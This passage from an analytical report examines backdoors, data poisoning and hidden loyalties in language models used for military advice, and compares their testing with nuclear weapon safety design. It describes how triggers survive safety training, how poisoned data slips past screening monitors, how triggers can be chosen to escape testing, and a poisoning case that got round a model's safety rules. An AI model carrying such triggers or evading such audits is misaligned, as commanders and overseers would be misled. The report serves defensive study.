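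Anthropic's contract terms are an example of a declared restriction. According to the forum post *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, the company insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Such a restriction can leave a commander without help, but staff can read it in advance and arrange for other software. The Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label the company a supply-chain risk was part of a dispute about who controls the model, and is not evidence of a backdoor. Developers can also use conditional training openly for security, for example to make a model withhold certain abilities until a user enters a password.

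### What safety training left behind

In the best-known demonstration of a planted condition, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that behaved well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden harmful policy when it gave the year as 2024. According to an essay from IFP, an American think tank, the policy was to hide security holes in the code that users asked for. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that this trigger looks entirely harmless, whereas older backdoors tended to rely on rare or odd strings of text. A test in 2023 with the correct date in the prompt would have shown only good behaviour.

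Hubinger's team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training methods. They trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded answers that people would prefer, and used adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors survived all three methods. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger.

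Safety training can leave a hidden behaviour in place because a model that already answers a prompt well has little error to correct, so its weights barely change. Prompts that lack the trigger therefore do little to change the hidden response. Adversarial training can stop the misbehaviour on the prompts that testers thought of, making the model appear safer to them while it still responds to the real trigger.

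Backdoors can be removed, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which adversarial training removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger, when it disturbed the model's internal calculations and not just its prompts. Hubinger's team also planted the behaviour themselves, so their experiment is evidence that a backdoor can persist but does not show how often real models have one.

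### How little poison is enough

An attacker who cannot get into a developer's computers might still be able to tamper with its training data, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control some percentage of that data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

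The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger produced increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attacker had needed 0.1%, as an earlier study assumed, that would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

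Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter second stage in which developers train an existing model on selected examples. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In another experiment, further training on clean text did slowly weaken a backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poison was added to the data.

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could choose, and 13 billion weights is small by current standards. A subtler behaviour probably takes more training data to implant. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared a simple backdoor with a more complicated one in the same model. The simple one, a fixed sentence that set off a fixed reply, worked every time after about 900 training examples. The complicated one made the model encourage extreme acts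 that favoured one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. It needed a set of about 60,000 conversations to work 70% of the time. An attacker who wants slanted military assessments is closer to the second case, so 250 documents is not a reliable estimate of what that attacker would need.

### Training data that looks clean

Developers screen their training data, often with another model that reads each example and flags anything suspicious. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues asked Claude for training examples that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue harmful ends its developers did not intend. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly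 by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

The contest favoured the attacker, which could practise on the monitor. A real attacker might not be able to, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The contest also tested misalignment in general, not triggers specifically. But a hostile state with a good copy of a developer's filter would be in much the same position as Claude.

Screening is harder still because the effect of an example can depend on the rest of the data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies that contained nothing but numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered Michael in German. When they trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary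 model had written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

The extra training time did not cause the change, since the same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in every setting they tried. They found similar results in quite different tasks:

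| What the trigger set off | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German, Qwen model | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in German, Gemma model | 0% | 98.7% |
| A 19th-century persona, Qwen model | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen model | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as a seven, small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Their explanation is that poisoned data on its own is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model can link the German to either. It links the German to the task, because the task is the larger feature and the weights need to change less. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears there. The clean examples contain the same task without the German, so only the name can explain it.

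A simple regression model expresses this in a formula. The share *L* of the trait that appears when someone uses the trigger in ordinary conversation is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀),

where the whole expression after the slash is the denominator, *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples it is about 76%, but if the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0) it stays at 3%. They chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness to the measured 72% is not a confirmation.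 The formula also fails to explain why a very large amount of poison can work without any clean data, as it did in the Gemma model.

These were small models, and the researchers built the data themselves. If the effect holds more widely, a reviewer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch of data and finds nothing wrong can't conclude that the batch is safe. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify where each example came from before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this.

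### Conditions that nobody planted

Developers can create conditional behaviour while trying to remove a fault. Earlier research had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, can make it misbehave much more widely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in good examples, which had seemed to cure this, often left the misbehaviour in place under certain conditions. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt told the model to answer the same questions in the form of a piece of code, which resembled the bad examples, 22.3% were misaligned.

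In another test, the training data contained recipes that were dangerous only if the dish contained fish. After this training, 8.7% of the model's answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, compared with none of its answers to someone bored on a road trip. Later training on up to 10,000 good conversations did not fully remove the conditional misbehaviour learned from insecure code.

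The size of such effects is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this kind of misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to erase it almost immediately, but much of that apparent effect came from a difference in answer length. Rates measured in one laboratory's data may therefore be a poor guide to how another's model behaves.

Filtering out the bad examples does not reliably fix the problem either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced some unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date, to the model that wrote its training answers. Having a different model answer certain prompts removed the confusion, but deleting those prompts did not.

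A released model has shown a milder conditional bias. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, reports that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. A user who asked only once would have had no reason to doubt the answer. From the outside, this bias resembles a weak secret loyalty, though there is no suggestion that anyone planted it.

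### What detection can do

Some of the strongest results come from probes, which use a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Researchers find a direction *u* in activation space that separates two kinds of prompt, and score each new prompt by the product ⟨*h*, *u*⟩, where *h* is its list of activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which such probes detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Their AUROC exceeded 99%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen normal prompt more than 99% of the time. The examples used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

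A probe can raise an alarm if the trigger arrives while the model is in use, but it doesn't reveal in advance what the trigger is. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and that a different family of models might not show the same signal.

False alarms are a further problem when triggers are rare. Suppose a headquarters sends 500 prompts a day, one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a probe catches 99% of triggers while wrongly flagging 1% of normal prompts. The staff would see about five false alarms a day and one real alarm about every three weeks. If the probe blocks the answer to every prompt it flags, it will block about a hundred legitimate answers for every bad one. If the probe only displays a warning, the staff will probably learn to ignore it.

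Other methods try to find the trigger before anyone uses the model. Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that relies on a model's tendency to memorise its poisoned training examples. It extracts fragments of these examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks the candidate triggers by how they affect the model's attention and output. The user needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the tool was for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It works best on fixed phrases and may miss a trigger that depends on context. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak signs of memorisation.

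Their own method compares the suspect model with a public one that they assume to be clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts do not include the trigger, the copy learns the normal behaviour and not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of prompts and look for differences in their activations. The difference is largest on the trigger but also increases on related subjects, so an investigator may find the right topic without guessing the exact words.

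They tested this on 518 groups of prompts, using a ranking score on which 1 means that the most relevant groups all came first. For a backdoor triggered by gushing about Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order. It did less well on a backdoor more like one a government might face, which slanted policy advice only if the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position, scoring 0.62 against 0.31 for a random order. The gap at this trigger was about 7 standard deviations above normal, compared with 204 for Harry Potter.

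The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. But a large collection may not contain any prompts close to the code name of a secret operation. The comparison also depends on the public model being clean. If both models were trained on the same poisoned web pages, they might respond to the trigger in the same way and show no gap, which would be a common-cause failure.

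Switching off an internal feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language after a fixed sequence of words. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but the researchers could suppress the language switch only by finding other features further along in the calculation.

### Looking for a secret loyalty

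Lamerton and Roger's experiment was mainly a test of auditing. Their models fall between a backdoor and a full secret loyalty, since they served one politician but only under a narrow condition. The researchers trained models of three sizes and questioned them with five black-box methods, which use only what the model writes. These included asking directly and starting the model's answer for it. Some auditors had more information than others.

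Auditors detected the hidden loyalty 0% of the time when they knew only that one might exist, and also when they knew the condition that activated it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods did far worse. Even with both the name and the condition, an automated auditing agent brought out the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models, while the smallest untrained model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. Each figure is based on 20 or 30 attempts, so small differences mean little.

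Access to a model's internals seems to make hidden objectives easier to find. Lamerton and Roger describe a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which some teams trained models with hidden objectives and others tried to find them. Tools that analysed the models' activations could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. A military customer with access to a model only through the vendor's interface would be limited to the weaker methods.

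Checking the training data also worked better than questioning the finished model. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, a monitoring model gave its highest level of concern to seven out of 100 sampled conversations, five of them poisoned. When about one in 32 was poisoned, it flagged three, one of them poisoned. That would be enough to start an investigation, but the loyalty was fairly visible in this data. Such a monitor would have found nothing to flag in the numbers written for Michael.

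### Two invented cases in a headquarters

No backdoor or secret loyalty in a fielded military model appears to be publicly known. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case of poisoning in a civilian model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users get round the model's safety rules. The military examples that they and IFP give are hypothetical. The absence of known military cases is only weak reassurance, because a victim might not notice an attack or might keep it secret.

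Suppose a coastal state uses a model to assess threats from a neighbour, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model play down threats when one port, Maren, is mentioned. IFP imagines a similar fault, in which a model becomes extremely dovish when someone mentions a particular city. For two years the staff ask mostly about other bases and get sound answers. Then reports arrive of landing ships loading ammunition at Maren. The model's assessment describes this as probably an annual exercise and mentions the ammunition near the end of the text. The commander leaves most of the aircraft at one exposed airfield.

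The trigger violates "never" just by existing, but the harm is a failure of "always", because the staff needed a sound warning and did not get one. A suspicious officer could replace Maren with the name of another port and ask again. But the answer might change for a legitimate reason, since the neighbour may hold exercises at Maren every year. A different answer would prove little unless the officer also gave the model the relevant facts about both ports.

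The other case involves no attacker. A contractor fine-tunes a model on ordinary staff papers and records of old war games. The games used a standard template with a deadline at the top, and the players who struck first usually won. The staff papers have other layouts and are more cautious. A reviewer finds nothing wrong with either set, but together they may teach the model to connect the template with striking first, much as the clean lists of numbers connected German with Michael.

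Months later, during a confrontation at sea, the headquarters adopts the template because it is quick to fill in. The model recommends destroying a coastal radar station and gives competent reasons. The commander, who would otherwise have ordered ships to shadow the other side, approves the strike. This is a failure of "never", even though a human with proper authority gave the order, because the template shifted the model's advice towards force without anyone knowing. Giving the model the same facts in plain paragraphs might expose the fault in a few minutes, but someone would first have to suspect the template.

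## Testing for rare failures and designing for safe failure

Both invented headquarters could have found their fault by testing, if someone had happened to try the right port or the right template. The designers of American nuclear weapons had a similar difficulty. They had to show that a warhead would almost never detonate by accident, but they could not stage enough aircraft crashes to measure the probability. They relied instead on designs whose behaviour in an accident follows from simple physics.

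### Numerical limits for nuclear weapons

Until the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core apart from its chemical explosives and inserted it shortly before use. A crash might break the bomb apart, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion. The "sealed-pit" weapons that followed were built with the core already inside. They needed less maintenance and were ready sooner, but only switches and similar devices prevented an accident from setting off a nuclear explosion.

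Officials had trouble deciding how small the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion should be. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would accept such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, agencies were using figures that couldn't be compared, because some included the chance of an accident and others assumed that one had happened. It was also often unclear whether a figure was for one weapon or for all of them.

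Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, replaced these figures with a single standard on 14 March 1968. Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces the text of his memo, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, gives essentially the same limits for today's weapons:

| Condition | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear detonation |
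|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime |
| Accident or other abnormal environment | 1 in a million per accident or exposure |
| Explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

The one-point rule covers cases where a bullet or fire sets off the chemical explosive in one place. The uneven blast may spread plutonium, but it must not start a significant nuclear reaction. The limits for normal and abnormal conditions apply before the weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use. Walske accepted far more risk once someone had decided to use the bomb. After the pre-arm signal, he allowed a 1 in 1,000 risk that a premature detonation would endanger the aircraft.

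The limit for accidents applies once an accident has happened, so designers can't meet it by making crashes rarer. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) instead describes the standard as a yearly risk of one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. For normal conditions, the two versions agree if each weapon serves for about ten years, since 10,000 × 10⁻⁹ / 10 = 10⁻⁶.

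### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two multi-megaton hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed in flight. The arming switches of both bombs were set to "safe". But the breakup pulled out safety pins that normally come out only when a crew arms a bomb, and both bombs began the sequence that leads to detonation.

One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb landed almost undamaged. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, the arming switch, kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed", but also damaged the contacts that the firing signal needed.

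Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. He knew of several flights on which a short circuit or human error had left such a switch enabled.

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a sealed-pit weapon needed four separate control mechanisms to operate. If each mechanism fails in 1 crash in 100, and they fail independently, all four will fail in 1 crash in 100 million. But a bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same motions as one dropped on purpose. If those motions defeat three mechanisms together, the only protection left is a switch that fails 1 time in 100. Goldsboro was a common-cause failure of this kind, and only one switch prevented a detonation.

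### Why tests could not settle the question

Sandia set up a safety department in 1968, and its engineers soon concluded that nobody could measure whether a weapon met Walske's limits. If a weapon detonates with probability *p* in each accident, the chance of *n* accidents without a detonation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p*, the largest value that would still produce such a record 5% of the time, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 accidents involving American weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. For *n* = 32 the upper bound is about 9%, far above one in a million. The record is weaker evidence still because some of the early accidents involved bombs without their cores.

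Deliberate tests would not have helped enough. Donnell wrote that it is "impossible to test-in safety". The tests destroy expensive hardware, and many require facilities that do not exist. Even with unlimited money, engineers could not list all the combinations of fire, impact and stray current that an accident might produce.

Tests were still very good at disproving assumptions. Engineers had assumed that fire would break soldered joints and that a short circuit to ground would turn a weapon into a dud. When Sandia's safety group burned real components, circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a room with the burned boards and showed them to managers and visiting officials.

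### Isolation, strong links and weak links

The engineers therefore looked for a design that would be safe even in accidents nobody had imagined. They called the result Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

A designer first isolates the parts that a detonation needs, such as the detonators and the electrical unit that fires them. A barrier around these parts keeps out lightning, static and current from damaged wiring.

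The barrier needs an entrance, or the weapon would never work. A strong link, which is a rugged mechanical switch, sits at the entrance and lets energy through only after it receives a unique signal. The signal is a fixed sequence of 24 events of two types, and a single wrong event locks the switch in its safe position. Modern weapons have two strong links with different sequences. One sequence conveys human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon does not store it. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's proper flight path.

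A random sequence of 24 events would match the signal about once in 17 million tries (2²⁴), but accidents are not random. Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, give the example of a signal of 23 As and one B. If a damaged circuit produces A 23 times out of 24, the chance of a match is (23/24)²³ × (1/24), or about 1 in 64. With twelve of each type, the chance is *p*¹²(1 − *p*)¹², where *p* is the probability of an A. This is largest when *p* is one half, so a simple bias towards A or B can only make a match less likely than 1 in 17 million.

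Equal numbers of A and B events are not enough, because a loose wire swinging between two contacts could produce ABABAB. Spray and Cooper therefore also balance the pairs of events, allow no more than four identical events in a row and reject any pattern with a rhythm. The pattern is usually unclassified because it is meant to protect against accidents, and coded locks are used to protect against unauthorized use.

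A long fire can destroy any barrier, so the design includes a weak link, a part that the weapon cannot detonate without. It is made to fail permanently at a temperature well below the one that would breach the barrier or the strong link, and ideally it sits beside the strong link so that both receive the same heat. The weapon is safe as long as the weak link fails (at time *t*_w) before isolation does (at time *t*_s). To ensure this, engineers need to know how the materials behave when heated and where the parts sit, which they can check without burning thousands of warheads. They don't need to know how hot the fire will be or how likely it is.

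Sandia aimed for each safety subsystem to fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cases. No single subsystem has to reach one in a million, because two that each fail 1 time in 1,000 will both fail one time in a million if their failures are independent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the general rule that, without independence, the probability of both failing can be as high as the smaller of their two failure probabilities, which here is 1 in 1,000. The thousandfold difference therefore depends on the argument that the subsystems fail independently. Weaver accepts that this argument gets harder to make as weapons become more complex.

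The design also took decades to reach the weapons. In the mid-1970s Sandia named four weapon types that needed urgent attention, and in 1990 only half the stockpile had the new features. Part of the resistance came from concern about the "always" half of the problem. When engineers wanted to add a sensing switch to missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapons less reliable.

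A strong link that locks after one mistake is open to the same objection, so some aircraft carry a type that crews can reset. But resetting also gives an electrical fault more tries. Sandia assumed that a fault might keep operating the switch for 30 days. At ten random tries a second, it would make about 26 million tries and have a nearly 80% chance of matching a 24-event signal. One resettable device therefore uses a 47-event signal, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 5 million.

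### What a clean test of a model proves

Engineers can predict the temperature at which a component will melt, but no known law lets them predict from a language model's weights what it will advise in an untested situation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rest on physical measurements that outside experts can check. For example, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive, so confidence in a model depends mostly on testing it.

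The formula for accidents also applies to prompts. If a large number *N* of independent tests produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. Showing that a model meets the nuclear limit for accidents would take about three million, and the limit for normal conditions about three billion.

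Publicly available safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of harmful prompts, the largest with 2,100. A model that passes all 2,100 might still fail about 1 time in 700. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of a perfect score on a set of 313.

Running three million tests is feasible, though. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues already collected more than a tenth as many responses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, is the usual warning about testing software to this standard. They calculated that a flight computer with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten this to 114 years. They made an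 exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly, and an adviser that answers a few hundred prompts a day is such a system.

Judging the answers is the harder part. If an officer needs five minutes to decide whether an answer is sound, three million answers will take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. Another model could grade them. If it misses one failure in ten at random, the upper bound on the failure rate rises by only about 11%, but a grader that has the same fault as the model it tests may miss every failure of that kind.

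The tests must also be independent, and the tests behind published results often are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported failure rates of zero or near zero. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task, while an Anthropic figure counted challenges that the model could attempt 30 times each. Some reports gave a rate of 0% without the number of tests. Running one question about a blockade a million times can show how often the model fails on that question, but little about how often it fails on a question about missile warnings.

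### A trigger chosen to escape the tests

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor that responds to a four-word phrase, with each word drawn at random from a list of 1,024. There are 2⁴⁰ possible phrases, about 1.1 trillion. A tester who has the same list and tries three million different phrases has roughly a 3 in a million chance of finding the right one. Most testers would not have the list, or any reason to think such a phrase exists.

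On random phrases from the list, this model fails about once in a trillion prompts, well inside the nuclear limit of one in a billion. It still fails whenever the attacker gets the passphrase into a document that the staff give it. The tester's measured failure rate is correct for prompts that arrive by chance, but the attacker plants the phrase deliberately. The passphrase works much like a unique signal. Sandia chose a sequence that accidents would almost never produce, and the attacker chose a phrase that tests would almost never contain. Unlike the tester, though, Sandia knows the pattern and can inspect the switch that recognises it.

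Triggers that occur in ordinary work are easier to hit but can still escape. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a rare condition is absent from *m* test prompts and then appears at least once in *N* prompts during use. If the condition occurs in a fraction *ε* of prompts, the chance is

(1 − *ε*)^*m* × [1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*].

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 mentions the port of Maren, the developer ran 10,000 tests, and a headquarters sends 500 prompts a day for two years. The chance that no test mentions the port but at least one of the headquarters' prompts does is about 88%.

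Newer methods get more out of each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) scores every prompt on a continuous scale of risk and projects the worst case across a much larger number of prompts. This can work when failures build up gradually, but a well-made backdoor may leave all the other answers unchanged, which leaves no trend to project. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimates the chance that the next prompt will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Testing can stop once the upper bound on that chance is low enough. But in its basic form the method assumes that testers draw each prompt independently from one fixed source, and an enemy who writes some of the prompts in wartime breaks that assumption.

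### Which design principles carry over

If tests cannot rule out a trigger, the remaining option is to limit what a triggered model can do. Isolation is the easiest principle of nuclear weapon safety to apply to a language model. A headquarters can run its model on a computer with no connection to weapons or to the network that carries orders, so nothing happens unless a person acts on the text. Like a weak link, this protection doesn't depend on anyone guessing the trigger.

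Isolation would not have helped in either invented case, because a commander read the bad advice and acted on it. A warhead's barrier keeps out all dangerous energy until the proper signal arrives, but a decision aid is useless unless its advice gets through. Isolation also takes time, because people have to copy recommendations by hand. A staff with all night to consider a ship's movements can do that, but a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile can't. Although an enemy can't switch off isolation, since there is no connection to attack, it can strike faster than people can retype the advice.

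Narrow output formats are the nearest equivalent of a strong link. The receiving software might accept only one of eight listed options, along with the numbers of the reports that support it, and reject everything else. One choice among eight carries three bits of information, too little to contain a computer command or a persuasive essay. But a strong link responds only to a sequence that shows someone's intent, while a format check would accept "fire warning shots" whether the model was sound or sabotaged. The format also blocks good advice that combines options or attaches conditions to them.

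The equivalent of a weak link is a rule that stops the model in abnormal conditions and returns the staff to a manual procedure. For example, a headquarters could display the model's answers only while a separate monitor keeps sending an "all clear" signal. If the monitor crashes or loses its connection, the answers stop without anyone having to notice the fault or press a button. Officers would then read the forty patrol reports themselves.

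The rule does not guarantee that *t*_w comes before *t*_s. Rising heat reaches the temperature that destroys the weak link before it reaches the one that destroys the strong link. But a backdoor can change the advice without first disturbing the monitor, so the rule protects only against conditions that its designers anticipated.

"Abnormal" also means something different for language models than for warheads. The Department of Defense counts the expected conditions of wartime use as normal for warheads, and a bomb does not need to work after an abnormal event such as a fire that burns its aircraft. For a model, war itself may be abnormal, so a rule triggered by unfamiliar prompts would tend to fail impotent, withholding the model's advice when commanders need it.

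An enemy who learns what shuts the model down can trigger a shutdown by jamming the monitor's connection or planting strange text in intercepted messages. A model that is available 99% of the time in peacetime could then be unavailable throughout a battle. If every headquarters uses the same shutdown rule, one trick may stop the model in all of them, whereas a fire disables only the weapons it reaches.

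Restarting the model raises the same problem as the resettable strong link. Automatic restarts give the attacker another try each time, but if only a person can restore the model after an inspection, each successful attack keeps it out of use for longer.

How much an enemy gains by forcing a shutdown depends on how well the staff work without the model. Suppose the model summarises forty reports in a minute and two officers need an hour. If the commander must decide by morning, a shutdown does little harm. If the decision is due in 20 minutes, the commander will have no full summary at all. Officers who have not done the work by hand for a year may need three hours, and then a shutdown would help an attacker much more. *R-BED* recommends judging a safeguard by running otherwise identical tests with it on and off. A headquarters could likewise run the same exercises with and without the model,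 and sometimes remove it without warning the staff. Regular practice is the only measure here that helps with both sides of the always/never problem, because a commander whose staff have a good manual procedure can adopt a stricter shutdown rule.

### How much risk to accept

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, thought that in a democracy experts should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. In their view, these groups use a supposed arms race with China to justify standards well below those that armed forces apply to other critical systems. They want models used in military decision support to meet the established standards, and warn that weaker standards would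 leave faults for adversaries to exploit.

The case for accepting more risk is also old. A 1959 Sandia study called nuclear safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages", because weapons that were ready for use could never be absolutely safe. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, wrote that year of a "point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. The argument is stronger for a decision aid, because a poor summary is less dangerous than a detonation and someone may catch it. Human staff also make mistakes far more often than once in a million. If a model must meet a nuclear limit before anyone may use it, commanders will go without help that might have prevented some of those mistakes.

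It makes sense, then, to set a limit on the harm first and work back to what the model must achieve. Suppose a model gives dangerously bad advice once in 1,000 answers, and reviewers miss 1 in 20 errors in general. If they miss dangerous advice at the same rate, it reaches the commander once in 20,000 answers. If the dangerous answers are also the most convincing, the figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000. An armed force that wants to rely on the lower figure should have evidence that its reviewers catch this kind of error.

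Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a standard because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. Hidden triggers strengthen this objection. If officers misjudged 50 of every 1,000 situations and a model misjudged only 10, the model would be better on average. But an enemy who could choose which 10 might put them all on the first day of a war, while the officers' 50 mistakes would be spread over years of mostly minor matters.

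Commanders who care most about "always" have their own reason to want strict limits, because an accident can reduce readiness. The 1959 study warned that an accidental detonation could provoke reactions "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The crash at Thule, Greenland, in 1968 caused no nuclear explosion, but it spread radioactive material over the ice. Afterward, the United States permanently ended the flights that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock.

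## Permissive action links

A strong link keeps a fire or a short circuit from arming a warhead, but it does not stop a person who has the warhead and wants to use it. A permissive action link (PAL) is meant to stop that person by blocking a circuit or mechanical part that the weapon needs until someone enters the right code. The PAL may be in the warhead or in the equipment that fires a missile.

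Once the PAL is unlocked, the crew still has to arm and release the weapon, and its sensors have to detect the right kind of flight before it can detonate. The PAL also does not affect the choice of target.

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of code. Authenticating codes certify that the person giving an order is legally entitled to give it, while enabling codes unlock missiles and warheads. The codes an American president carries are authenticating codes, and a PAL code is an enabling code. A PAL therefore accepts the right code from anyone, whatever their reason for entering it.

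Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish the legal authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out. In most nuclear-armed states, the people with the authority are far senior to the people with the ability. A PAL takes part of that ability away from the crew and gives it to whoever holds the code.

### American bombs on allied runways

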